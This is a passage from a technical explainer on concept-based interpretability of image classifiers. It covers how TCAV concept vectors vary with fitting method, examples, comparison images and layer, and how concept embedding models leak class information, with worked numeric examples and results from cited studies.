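The second result holds because a multi-run average depends partly on which examples were randomly assigned to each run. The smooth score is the average over that random variation. The proof assumes normally distributed CAVs and a known covariance, which in practice has to be estimated. In the bird experiments, the smooth score had the lowest variance of the four scores tested, and the ordinary TCAV score had the highest. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so the benefit is mainly that individual scores are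 more reliable.

Martin had tried the simpler remedy of counting only sensitivities above a small threshold. One way to set the threshold was to compute sensitivities for CAVs fitted to two sets of random images and take their mean plus two standard deviations. This removed much of the noise in Martin's examples, but it only moves the jump, so inputs near the threshold can now flip instead of inputs near zero.

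### Which fitting method to use, and what it costs

Martin's results for "striped" and "zebra" already favoured the difference of means. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the TCAV score at two layers of Inception v3, the second deeper in the network.

| Method | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| One SVM, 50 random images | 0.83 ± 0.05 | 0.48 ± 0.28 |
| Average of 100 SVMs fitted to the same data | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.45 ± 0.17 |
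| Difference of means, 50 random images | 0.87 ± 0.01 | 0.56 ± 0.09 |
| Difference of means, 500 random images | 0.87 ± 0.01 | 0.56 ± 0.04 |

Averaging many SVMs fitted to the same data removes the randomness of the fitting software, and that alone cut the standard deviation at the late layer from 0.28 to 0.17. For the difference of means, going from 50 to 500 random images halved the standard deviation. It would have fallen to about a third if the variance were proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. But Martin also varied which concept images went into each fit, and adding random images can't remove the variation this causes.

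Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between CAVs computed in the same network from the same 60 concept images, but with 30 different draws of 60 random images. For FastCAV, which gives the same direction as the difference of means, the average similarity ranged from 0.60 to 0.83 across eight large image networks. The SVM's average ranged from 0.22 to 0.45 across the seven networks for which it finished within four days. Two CAVs with a similarity of 0.22 are 77 degrees apart.

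The 1/N law gives a rough idea of what more random images would do. For the difference of means, the expected cosine similarity between two refits is approximately

$$\frac{L^2}{L^2 + V/N},$$

where $L$ is the length of the limiting CAV and $V/N$ the total variance. FastCAV's average for ResNet50 was 0.82 with 60 random images. With 600, the formula gives about 0.98, which would reduce the typical angle between two CAVs from 35 degrees to 12. This is an extrapolation from an average over many concepts and layers, so individual concepts could do much better or worse.

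Schmalwasser and colleagues acknowledge that some of FastCAV's advantage comes from using the same concept average in every refit. High similarity between directions from different refits therefore doesn't show that they represent the concept.

Other settings also affect the variance. In the income network, Wenkmann and Garreau found that the CAV varied less with a stronger penalty in logistic regression, which makes sense because a very strong penalty turns the CAV into the difference of means. The layer and the method of rescaling activations before the fit also affected how much the CAV varied, but using more random examples reduced the variation in every case. They advise working out how many random examples are needed again for each new network, layer or implementation.

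The difference of means is also the fastest method. Computing time grew in proportion to $N$ for all three ways of fitting a CAV, and with the square of $N$ for concept activation regions. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a 46-fold speedup over logistic regression, but Schmalwasser and colleagues measured that figure against the SVM. On chest X-rays, they measured 6.4 seconds per CAV for a form of logistic regression, 0.44 for the SVM and 0.006 for FastCAV.

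For ViT-B/16, computing a CAV took 1.1 seconds with FastCAV and about 50 seconds with the SVM. The 500 refits that Kim and colleagues typically used would take nine minutes with FastCAV and seven hours with the SVM, for one concept at one layer. An analyst who switches to FastCAV can therefore use large sets of random examples and still do many runs.

Neither of these reduces the variation that comes from the concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau's theory holds those examples fixed, so it omits this variation, which is the term $\Sigma_{\text{concept}}/n$ in the covariance formula for the difference of means. Suppose a second analyst collects 50 new pictures of stripes, and concept activations vary as much as random ones. With 50 random examples, the concept and random examples each contribute half of the total variance, so raising the number of random examples to 5,000 removes just under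 half of the total. The theory also holds the network fixed, and retraining would change the activations and gradients used to compute all of these quantities.

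## How the concept direction depends on the examples and the layer

Repeated fits on one network converge to the same CAV as the number of random examples, N, grows, because the CAV's variance falls roughly as 1/N. The direction they converge to depends on the analyst's choice of concept images, comparison images, and layer.

### Different pictures of the same concept

In an early measurement of this problem, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2022) compared CAVs learned from two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. They used a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and fitted the CAVs by logistic regression on the last layer before the outputs. Across all 32 concepts, the CAVs ranked a picture with the concept above one without it 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087, which corresponds to an angle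 of 85 degrees. The two for "rock" were practically at right angles.

These similarities are slightly higher than unrelated directions would give. Two random directions in this layer's 512-dimensional space typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. "Ceiling" reached 0.27 and "person" 0.25, and only three of the 32 similarities were negative. But "sofa", which both separators detected more than 90% of the time, had a similarity of −0.01.

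The figure of 0.087 reflects several causes. The concept and non-concept pictures changed at the same time, and Ramaswamy and colleagues report no baseline from two halves of the same collection, which would show how much of the disagreement is sampling noise. They suspect the collections are too different. Pictures labelled "bedroom" in Pascal, for example, tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while those in ADE20k show the whole room. They advise using a collection that resembles the network's training data.

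### Noise that tilts a classifier

Logistic regression may account for part of the disagreement. As in the earlier lighting example, a classifier tilts its CAV to cancel unrelated variation, and Pahde and colleagues derive the size of this tilt. Suppose stripes add 1 to the first of an activation's two numbers, both numbers have independent noise with a variance of 0.25, and lighting adds noise with a variance of 1 along the diagonal. The best separating direction is then (1, −0.67), which is 34 degrees away from the effect of stripes, (1, 0), and using more pictures doesn't reduce this angle.

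Now suppose that in a second collection the unrelated variation runs along the other diagonal, so that one number rises as the other falls. The best separating direction becomes (1, 0.67). The two CAVs are 67 degrees apart, even though stripes have the same effect in both collections. The difference of means is (1, 0) for both, apart from sampling noise.

The methods differ because a classifier predicts the label from the activation, while the difference of means comes from predicting each entry of the activation from the label. Noise unrelated to the label averages out of the difference of means. A classifier's weights also depend on the scale of the entries. If one entry becomes 1,000 times larger, logistic regression without a penalty gives it a weight 1,000 times smaller, so that entry contributes almost nothing to the CAV's direction.

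Pahde and colleagues also tested the directions on a practical task that did not depend on their own definition of the true direction. They trained networks on skin images in which 1% of the melanomas carried a timestamp, then fine-tuned the networks with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp CAV. A more accurate CAV should remove more of the network's reliance on the timestamp. For ResNet18, accuracy on test images that all carried a timestamp was 54% before this correction. It rose to 73% with the difference of means and to at most 60% with any of four classifiers. This gain came with a drop in accuracy on clean images, from 84% to 76%. On hand X-rays with artificially brightened images, logistic regression worked better than the difference of means for the same network, with 74% against 67%.

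The difference of means corrects only for variation unrelated to the concept, and Pahde and colleagues leave the separation of correlated concepts to future work. They also did not compare collections as different as ADE20k and Pascal, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement between those two the method would remove.

### Importance scores when the collection changes

An explanation can depend on the image collection even without a concept vector. Ramaswamy and colleagues also used a regression to predict the network's output directly from human labels of what each picture contains. For the class "hockey arena", the regression picked out grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard on ADE20k, but plaything and road on Pascal. A collection with hardly any ice rinks contains little evidence about whether ice rinks matter to the network.

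Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, argue that importance estimates should take this lack of evidence into account. Their method, U-ACE, uses the vision-language model CLIP to measure how well each picture matches a phrase such as "ice rink", so it needs no labelled concept examples. For each concept, it also finds the linear combination of the explained network's activations that best reproduces CLIP's matches. Each picture then gets a concept value $m$ and a margin of error $s$:

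$$m = \cos\theta\,\cos\alpha, \qquad s = \sin\theta\,\sin\alpha.$$

Here $\cos\theta$ is CLIP's match between the picture and the phrase, and $\cos\alpha$ measures how well the linear combination reproduces CLIP's matches across the collection. The value is close to CLIP's match and the error is small when the combination reproduces those matches almost perfectly, but the value shrinks and the error grows if the network doesn't represent the concept.

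A regression then predicts the class output from the concept values, with a penalty that pulls the weights of uncertain concepts towards zero. In a simplified case, Piratla and colleagues show that a concept's weight is approximately

$$\frac{u \cdot w}{u \cdot u + \lambda\sigma^2},$$

where $w$ is the direction the output depends on, $u$ is the concept's average direction, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in that direction and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $u \cdot w = 0.5$ and $u \cdot u = 1$, a concept without noise gets a weight of 0.5. If $\lambda\sigma^2 = 4$, it gets only 0.1.

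Piratla and colleagues repeated the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal with 730 concepts and 50 scene classes. They converted each importance score into a rank between 0 and 1 and measured how much the ranks changed between collections, counting only concepts with some importance:

| Method | Average change in rank |
|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.41 |
| Regression on human labels | 0.41 |
| Two CLIP-based methods that ignore uncertainty | 0.32 and 0.33 |
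| U-ACE | 0.19 |

For scale, a concept at the top of one list and at a random place in the other would change by 0.5 on average. U-ACE more than halves the change found with TCAV. The result for human labels is just as informative, because it suggests that importance scores would still change a lot even if a method detected every concept perfectly. (This figure may be somewhat inflated, since that regression gives many concepts a weight of exactly zero and the ranking breaks ties alphabetically.)

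U-ACE's advantage comes partly from assigning near-zero importance to concepts that are rare or missing in a collection. This is reasonable when a concept's importance is unknown, but a reader who sees only the score might conclude that the network does not use the concept. U-ACE also doesn't account for concepts that CLIP has not learned well, as Piratla and colleagues acknowledge, which would matter for specialised medical terms. Its weights describe associations within a collection, whereas TCAV measures how the output changes when an activation moves.

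### What the concept is compared with

A CAV computed as the difference of means, $v = \bar x - \bar z$, depends directly on the non-concept examples. If the analyst switches to another kind of non-concept picture, their average activation changes from $\bar z$ to $\bar z'$, and the CAV changes by $\bar z - \bar z'$. Using more pictures of each kind makes the estimate of this shift more precise but does not remove the shift.

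In the earlier example with two numbers per activation, the striped pictures averaged (6, 4) and the random ones (2, 1), giving a CAV of (4, 3). If the analyst instead compares the striped pictures with plain-coated animals that average (5, 1), the CAV becomes (1, 3), which is 35 degrees away. The sensitivity changes sign for three of the five zebra photographs, and the TCAV score falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Neither direction is wrong, but the new one is closer to "striped, given that this is an animal", while the old one also includes whatever distinguishes these animals from random photographs.

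*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) uses Elements, a collection of synthetic images that each contain four objects whose colours, shapes and textures the researchers control. CAVs for different colours had negative cosine similarities, from which Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network's "red" direction also means "not green" and "not blue". The negative similarities may instead come from calculating each CAV as the mean of the concept examples minus the mean of the random examples. The random examples contain every colour, so the "red" CAV is red minus the average of all colours, which would give negative similarities even if the network represented each colour independently. For $n$ equally common colours whose directions are at right angles and equally long, the similarity between two colour CAVs is $-1/(n-1)$, or −0.5 for three colours and −0.2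 for six. Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative similarities in the version with six colours, so at least part of "not green" probably comes from the random examples.

In a medical example, they fine-tuned a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma and fitted CAVs for clinical concepts with 70 images each. When they used random skin images for comparison, the separators reached accuracies of only 50% to 65%. Using images labelled as lacking the feature raised this to between 60% and 75%, but the CAV for regular vascular structures then had a positive similarity (0.11) with only one other concept, irregular vascular structures, which should be its opposite. This pattern disappeared with random images.

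Nicolson and colleagues attribute the similarity to the shared comparison images. Both CAVs point from lesions without vascular structures to lesions with them, so both partly represent their presence. A researcher interested in irregularity could compare irregular structures directly with regular ones, as in relative TCAV. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores, although many of the scores agreed across layers and matched what a dermatologist would expect.

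Deliberately chosen inputs can also shift TCAV scores, as *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* demonstrates, so an audit should record who selected them.

### Related concepts

Concepts that occur together in the training data can have similar CAVs, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They trained networks on three versions of Elements. When colour and shape were independent, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, their similarity was slightly positive. When all triangles were red and all red objects were triangles, the two CAVs were almost as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for the same concept.

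Even the small similarity affected the TCAV scores. In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" had a high score for the class "striped triangles", although the class wasn't defined by colour. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading because the network recognised striped triangles in all 2,374 test images that contained one, whatever the colour. The network therefore probably didn't need red, but red may still have raised the output a little. Every red object in these images is a triangle, so red is useful evidence for one.

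The same problem occurs with real photographs. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, "hedge" was among the concepts closest to "sidewalk", and many of the hedge pictures showed a hedge beside a path or road. Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking whether the similarities between related CAVs make sense, and remembering that a high score may reflect a related concept. This helps an analyst notice entanglement but doesn't remove it. To separate hedges from paths, the analyst would need pictures of each without the other, and even then the network may not represent them separately.

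### Where the concept appears in the image

In a convolutional network, each position in a layer's grid of activations responds mainly to one area of the image, so a CAV has separate entries for the left and right sides. If all the concept examples show stripes on the left, the CAV can come to represent "stripes on the left".

Nicolson and colleagues measure how a CAV varies across image positions by reshaping it into the layer's spatial grid and computing the length of the vector at each position, which they call the spatial norm. When the stripes in the concept examples could appear anywhere, the spatial norms averaged over 30 CAVs were uniform, but individual CAVs were uneven in ways that changed with the random examples. When the stripes were restricted to one side, the norms on the other side were close to zero, and those positions contributed almost nothing to the TCAV score.

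This dependence can be useful. In a network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the score for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from the scores of random CAVs. The network had learned that position matters, which a single "striped" CAV would not reveal. In preliminary tests, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 also showed differences between left and right, but they were smaller.

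If a concept's position should not matter, the analyst can try to balance it across the example images. In the melanoma network, the CAV for "dark borders" had its largest spatial norms at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images improved the separator's accuracy but made the spatial norms only slightly more even. Nicolson and colleagues infer that the network itself represents dark borders unevenly, which balanced examples can't change.

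### Why a direction has no exact counterpart in another layer

Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns an activation $a$ in an early layer into the activation of a later one. Moving $a$ along an early CAV, $v_1$, changes the later activation by

$$f(a + v_1) - f(a).$$

An exact counterpart $v_2$ in the later layer would have to equal the change that adding $v_1$ causes there, for every input. If the function $f$ from the earlier layer to the later one were linear, this change would always be the same and $v_2$ would exist. But networks include non-linear steps, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose $v_1$ adds 1 to a number that then goes through ReLU. The result rises by 1 if the number starts at 2, by 0.5 if it starts at −0.5, and not at all if it starts at −3, so no fixed $v_2$ can match all three.

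More generally, Nicolson and colleagues prove that $v_1$ has an exact counterpart only if $f$ is the sum of a linear part and a part that repeats exactly with every step of $v_1$. A trained network is unlikely to have that form. For the tiny steps that TCAV uses, each photograph has a counterpart, $J_f(a)\,v_1$, where $J_f(a)$ is the matrix of rates at which each number in the later layer changes with each number in the earlier one. This counterpart differs between photographs because $J_f(a)$ depends on the activation.

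Nicolson and colleagues measured the mismatch between layers for the concept "striped" in ResNet-50. They moved activations a small step along the CAV in one layer, did the same with the CAV of a later layer, and compared the results. Ordinary CAVs matched better than random ones, but a mismatch remained even after they adjusted the later vector to minimize it.

TCAV scores for the same class and concept can conflict between layers. For tigers and leopards, "striped" had a positive effect in a late layer of ResNet-50 but no clear effect in earlier ones, although the linear classifiers used to find the concept direction were more than 96% accurate in every layer tested. Across 96 combinations of class and concept in ResNet-50, however, about 93% of the layers agreed on average on whether the effect was positive or negative. In 14% of the combinations, the layers disagreed at least as much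 as a six-to-two split. Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting CAVs at several layers.

### One vector for all layers

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, instead build one global vector per concept and use it to make the layers agree. The method has four steps:

1. For each layer, train a pair of small networks, an encoder that compresses CAVs to a common length and a decoder that restores them.
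2. Train another network to bring the compressed CAVs for the same concept closer together across layers, and to keep them apart from CAVs fitted to random pictures.
3. Combine the aligned vectors into one, with a training objective that penalises differences between the layers' TCAV scores and also penalises moving too far from the layers' own concept vectors.
4. Decode the combined vector for each layer and compute TCAV scores as usual.

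The table shows the mean and standard deviation across layers for the class "zebra".

| Concept | GoogLeNet, TCAV | GoogLeNet, GCAV | MobileNetV2, TCAV | MobileNetV2, GCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.78 ± 0.19 | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.15 | 0.60 ± 0.02 |
| Zigzagged | 0.65 ± 0.23 | 0.50 ± 0.03 | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.63 ± 0.03 |
| Dotted | 0.46 ± 0.22 | 0.37 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.13 | 0.41 ± 0.02 |

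GCAV makes the layers agree much more closely, but step 3 trains for this agreement, so it isn't independent evidence that the scores are right. In MobileNetV2, "zigzagged" scores slightly higher than "striped" before and after GCAV, which only makes this ranking more consistent. When He and colleagues removed the terms that keep the vectors close to the originals, all scores for "striped" collapsed to about 0.5. The layers then agreed, but the scores no longer contained any information about the concept. The scores also depend on how the two penalties are balanced. With equal weights, "striped" scored 0.84 ± 0.17 in GoogLeNet instead of 0.70 ± 0.04.

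Agreement across layers isn't always desirable, either. Nicolson and colleagues generated images that strongly match the "car" CAV at different depths of ResNet-50. The images showed box-like shapes for earlier layers and recognisable parts of cars for later ones. If the two CAVs represent different aspects of a car, different scores can both be correct, and forcing them to agree hides where in the network the class output starts to depend on whole cars. GCAV, introduced by He and colleagues, also starts with CAVs fitted to particular concept examples, so it can spread a misleading direction to every layer. They did not test it on a network whose reliance on the concept was known, which would show whether the agreed score is more accurate.

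Without such a test, it is safer to report each layer separately. In the melanoma network, the concept "ruler" had a positive effect in one layer and a negative effect in another, and the two separators' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. Nicolson and colleagues had no reason to trust one layer over the other, so they drew no conclusion about whether rulers affected the diagnosis.

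## How a concept embedding model represents a concept, and why it varies between inputs

Because a concept embedding model (CEM) computes its concept vectors afresh for each input, they vary even within a single trained network.

### From a photograph to a species

The CEM that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed works in six steps:

1. An image network reduces the photograph to a short list of numbers, the hidden code $h$, which all concepts share.
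2. Each concept has two generators. One turns the hidden code into an active vector $c^+$, for when the concept is present, and the other into an inactive vector $c^-$, for when it is absent:
$$c^+ = a(W^+h + b^+), \qquad c^- = a(W^-h + b^-).$$
The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are learned, and $a$ is a leaky ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and shrinks negative ones to a small fraction.
3. A scoring function turns the two vectors into the probability $p$ that the concept is present. It applies $\sigma$, the function from logistic regression, to a weighted sum of all their entries. All concepts use the same scoring weights.
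4. The concept's vector for this photograph is a mixture of the two:
$$c = p\,c^+ + (1-p)\,c^-.$$
5. The model joins the vectors of all concepts end to end. For the CUB birds, 112 concepts with 16 numbers each give a list of 1,792 numbers.
6. A label predictor, usually a single linear layer, calculates the class scores from this list.

Training adjusts all of these parts together to reduce a joint loss,

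$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{concept}}.$$

The task loss penalises wrong class predictions, and the concept loss penalises concept probabilities that disagree with the concept labels. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two losses and was 5 for the bird dataset.

The concept loss depends only on the probability $p$, while the task loss depends on the output of the label predictor, which receives only the mixed vectors. The concept labels therefore determine whether $p$ should be high or low, but do not specify what else the vectors contain.

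### Correcting a concept

Take a model whose hidden code and concept vectors have only two numbers each. For one photograph of a grey-winged gull, the hidden code is (2, 1). The generators for "grey wing" have no offsets and these weights:

$$W^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^- = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The active vector is then (4, 1) and the inactive one (0, 2). With scoring weights of 0.4, 0.2, −0.5 and −2, the weighted sum is −2.2, which gives a probability of 0.1. The model has missed the grey wing, and the mixture is mostly the inactive vector:

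$$0.1 \times (4, 1) + 0.9 \times (0, 2) = (0.4, 1.9).$$

A person who can see the wing sets the probability to 1, and the mixture becomes (4, 1). If the label predictor's weights for this gull species are 1 and −0.5, the concept's contribution to the species score rises from −0.55 to 3.5.

The correction selects the active vector but does not change it. Whatever else that vector contains about the photograph also reaches the label predictor.

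Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that CEMs respond much better to such corrections if some are also made during training, a procedure they call RandInt. For each concept in each photograph, RandInt replaces $p$ with the true label, 1 or 0, with a probability of 0.25. When it does, the label predictor receives only the correct vector, so the task loss adjusts only that vector's generator. In the bird data, raising this probability slightly lowered accuracy when no concepts were corrected, and the benefit levelled off at around 0.25.

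### Why two grey wings get different vectors

A second photograph shows a grey-winged pigeon and has the hidden code (1, 3). Its active vector is (2, 3), which is 42 degrees from the gull's (4, 1). The two vectors differ even if a person sets both probabilities to 1.

This happens because nothing restricts the "grey wing" generator to information about wings. Its input is the whole hidden code, which has to contain the information needed for all 112 concepts and 200 species. In the bird models, the hidden code and each concept vector both have 16 entries. A 16-by-16 matrix is usually invertible, and so is a leaky ReLU, so one could typically recover the complete hidden code from the active vector of a single concept.

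Training encourages the model to keep this extra information because it can reduce the task loss. If gulls and pigeons both have grey wings, a "grey wing" vector that differs between them still lets the model tell them apart.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues saw this pattern when they plotted the vectors for "white wings" in two dimensions. The photographs with and without white wings formed two clear groups, each containing smaller clusters. Such plots can exaggerate clusters, but the nearest neighbours of five random test photographs in the full space also tended to be birds of the same type.

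Some of the variation comes from irrelevant parts of the input. In *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the backgrounds of bird photographs and found that a CEM's concept vectors changed considerably. With random backgrounds, the CEM's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 60.2%. The accuracy of a bottleneck model with one number per concept also fell, from 74.2% to 59.0%, so concept vectors can't be the only cause of the drop.

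### What an average vector hides

For a concept basis, an analyst can average a concept's active vectors over the set $S$ of photographs that show it:

$$\bar c^+ = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} c_i^+.$$

The average of the gull and pigeon vectors is (3, 2), which is about 20 degrees from one and 23 degrees from the other. If the vectors form separate clusters by species, the average can fall between the clusters and be unlike the vector for any actual photograph.

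The average also depends on how many photographs of each species the collection contains. If 90% of the grey-winged birds are gulls like the first and 10% are pigeons like the second, the average is (3.8, 1.2). With the shares reversed, the same network gives an average of (2.2, 2.8), which is 34 degrees away. More photographs reduce the random error in the average, as they do for a CAV, but they don't reduce its dependence on the mix of species.

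Cai and colleagues measure the variation within a concept by the average squared distance from the mean vector, which is 2 for the gull and the pigeon. This number is useful only relative to the length of the vectors. Doubling the length of every vector would quadruple the variance, but the model could make the same predictions if its scoring and label-predictor weights were halved.

Comparing the average vectors of two concepts also assumes that the "grey wing" and "grey tail" vectors use the same coordinates. Each concept has its own generators and its own weights in the label predictor. The scoring function is the only part using the vectors that all concepts share, and it constrains only a single weighted sum of 32 numbers. This is a fairly weak reason to expect the coordinates to match, and the assumption is even harder to justify between two separately trained networks.

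### The concept alignment score

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced the concept alignment score to measure how well a concept's vectors match its labels. They group the test photographs into clusters by their vectors for one concept, then check whether the photographs in each cluster have the same label. The measure for one clustering is its homogeneity,

$$1 - \frac{H(C \mid \Pi)}{H(C)},$$

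where $H(C)$ is the uncertainty about the concept label and $H(C \mid \Pi)$ is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the cluster. The alignment score averages this over all concepts and over many different numbers of clusters.

For example, if four of eight photographs show a grey wing, the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. If one cluster contains three of these four and one other photograph, and a second cluster contains the rest, knowing a photograph's cluster reduces the uncertainty only to 0.81 bits, so the homogeneity is 0.19. The homogeneity is 1 if every cluster contains only photographs with the same label.

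The score measures whether photographs with the concept are separate from those without it, so it can be high even when the concept's vectors aren't alike. For example, the vectors for grey-winged gulls and grey-winged pigeons could form two clusters far apart, and both clusters would count as perfectly homogeneous.

The table shows task accuracy and alignment scores, both out of 100, for the birds and for CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The CelebA models learned six facial attributes as concepts, but the classes depended on eight attributes.

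| Model | Accuracy, CUB | Alignment, CUB | Accuracy, CelebA | Alignment, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concept labels | 73.4 | 82.1 | 26.8 | 71.7 |
| CBM with yes-or-no concepts | 67.1 | 81.2 | 24.2 | 74.5 |
| CBM with probabilities | 73.0 | 80.8 | 25.1 | 75.6 |
| CEM | 77.1 | 86.1 | 30.6 | 79.5 |

On the bird images, a network trained without concept labels scored slightly higher than both CBMs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that this is because many bird concepts occur only in certain species, so clusters of the same species also tend to share concept labels. The CEM's higher score on these images could therefore partly reflect species information in its vectors.

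### Measuring the extra information

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this extra information, or leakage, with mutual information. The mutual information $I(A, B)$ is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. They distinguish between leakage about the class and leakage about other concepts. For a concept with true label $c$, learned value $\hat c$ and class $y$, the leakage about the class is

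$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c, y)}{H(y)} - \frac{I(c, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Suppose a class applies whenever at least one of two independent concepts is present, and each concept is present in half of the images. Knowing the first concept's label removes 38% of the uncertainty about the class. If the learned value for this concept removes 100% of the uncertainty, the leakage score is 0.62.

Parisini and colleagues first tested their scores on bottleneck models with one number per concept. A model that relies on leaked information should lose accuracy when a person replaces its concept values with the true ones. Across eight datasets, the correlation between this loss and class leakage ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and the correlation with leakage about other concepts ranged from 0.41 to 0.86. The oracle impurity score, an older measure based on small networks trained to predict each concept from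 the representation of another, had correlations from −0.06 to 0.82.

CEMs need a modified leakage measure. Estimates of mutual information depend on the number of dimensions, so one can't subtract the value for a yes-or-no label from the value for a 16-number vector. Parisini and colleagues therefore leave out the comparison with the true labels and compare CEMs with each other. Models whose vectors contained more information about the class had higher task accuracy, while concept accuracy was unrelated to task accuracy. This suggests that much of CEMs' task accuracy comes from leakage.

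Stronger concept training did not remove the leakage. When Parisini and colleagues increased the weight of the concept loss or the rate of practice corrections, each vector contained more information about its own concept, but also more about the others. Leakage in the probabilities $p$ fell at the same time, so anyone checking only the probabilities would have thought the problem was shrinking. Some of the extra information about other concepts may be harmless. If grey wings and grey tails usually occur together, a better "grey wing" vector also predicts grey tails better, and the measure can't separate this from leakage without a comparison with the true labels.

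Parisini and colleagues also found that RandInt's practice corrections can have a side effect, which they call alignment leakage. RandInt feeds the correct vector to the label predictor more often, so training can put more information about the class into that vector than into the wrong one. A correction then improves the prediction partly because it selects a more informative vector, which makes the concept appear more important than it is. They found this effect in the bird data and one synthetic dataset, but not in the other three datasets they tested.

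### Pulling the vectors together

Cai and colleagues' reliability-enhanced CEM adds two mechanisms to the original design. The first, concept mixup, pulls the active vector for each photograph that shows the concept towards the concept's average:

$$\beta\,\bar c^+ + (1-\beta)\,c^+.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the gull's vector moves from (4, 1) to (3.5, 1.5) and the pigeon's from (2, 3) to (2.5, 2.5), so the angle between them shrinks from 42 degrees to 22. An extra loss trains the model to predict the class from these adjusted vectors. The mixing requires the true concept labels, so it happens only during training.

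The second mechanism is meant to move irrelevant information, such as the background, into a separate vector. Training discourages this vector from predicting the class or depending on the concept vectors. A decoder must reconstruct the hidden code from the concept vectors and the separate vector together, so that no information is lost.

The new model's concept vectors were more alike across photographs and changed less when the background changed. On the birds, the alignment score rose from 86.1 for the CEM to 93.2 for the new model, while accuracy rose only from 79.0% to 79.8%. With random backgrounds, the new model's accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 60.2% for the CEM, but still almost 16 percentage points lower than with the original backgrounds.

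It is less clear whether leakage fell. The oracle impurity score, where lower is better, improved from 41 to 28 on CelebA but worsened from 44 to 57 on the birds. Cai and colleagues attribute the worse score to the measure, which they argue is unsuitable for correlated concepts. Parisini and colleagues also found the measure unreliable, since it was well above zero even for models that cannot leak. But the second mechanism may also contribute to the worse score, because it is designed to move information about the class out of the separate vector and into the concept vectors. This could make the concept vectors more robust to backgrounds while increasing leakage about the class.

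*V-CEM* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) gives each concept two learned centres, $\mu^+$ for present and $\mu^-$ for absent, which are the same for all inputs. For each input, the model produces a normal distribution of possible concept vectors. A penalty grows with the squared distance between the mean of that distribution and the matching centre. With a penalty weight of zero, the model behaves like a CEM. As the weight increases, it becomes more like an ordinary bottleneck model, and its accuracy falls.

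A cohesion score compares the distances between vectors with the same predicted concept state to the distances between vectors with opposite states. It approaches 1 when each state forms a tight, separate cluster and is close to 0 when the clusters overlap.

| Task | Cohesion, CEM | Cohesion, V-CEM | Accuracy, CEM | Accuracy, V-CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digit | 0.65 | 0.98 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
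| Sum of two digits | 0.65 | 0.85 | 69.8% | 73.1% |
| CelebA portraits | 0.32 | 0.41 | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.33 | 0.59 | 80.1% | 79.6% |
| Film reviews | 0.45 | 0.67 | 86.8% | 87.9% |

The higher cohesion is unsurprising, since the penalty trains for it. Accuracy barely fell, which is more notable. Cohesion rose only slightly for the portraits, where much of the variation within each concept remained.

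V-CEM also handles corrections differently. When a person confirms that a wing is grey, it replaces the concept's vector with the centre $\mu^+$, which doesn't depend on the photograph. When De Santis and colleagues added heavy random noise to the inputs, V-CEM responded to corrections about as well as ordinary bottleneck models did. The CEM hardly responded, because it computes both of its vectors from the noisy input. The study tested only random noise, so it isn't known whether V-CEM's advantage extends to other changes, such as new backgrounds.

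The centres give one vector per concept without averaging, so the vector does not depend on the mix of species in the analyst's collection. It still depends on the training data and seed, and De Santis and colleagues did not compare the centres from their three seeds.

MixCEM, the model in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), is a compromise that builds each concept vector from a global part, which is the same for all inputs, and a residual part specific to the input. The residual adds information that the concept labels lack when that information helps predict the class.

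### Why one might keep the variation

If every photograph had the same active and inactive vectors for a concept, the mixture would depend only on the probability $p$. With a linear label predictor, the CEM would then be equivalent to an ordinary bottleneck model with one number per concept. Its accuracy would be limited by how well the labelled concepts describe the classes. Variation around the mean vector may contain information that the labels lack, so Cai and colleagues' claim that it increases prediction errors can't be true in general.

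In a synthetic dataset from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, each input encodes two random arrows in a plane, and the class is whether the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. The two concept labels record only which side of a fixed line each arrow points to. The best rule based on these two labels would be right just 75% of the time. Bottleneck models with one number per concept reached 48%, no better than guessing, because their linear label predictor can't express that rule. The CEM reached 97%, so it must have used information beyond the concept labels.

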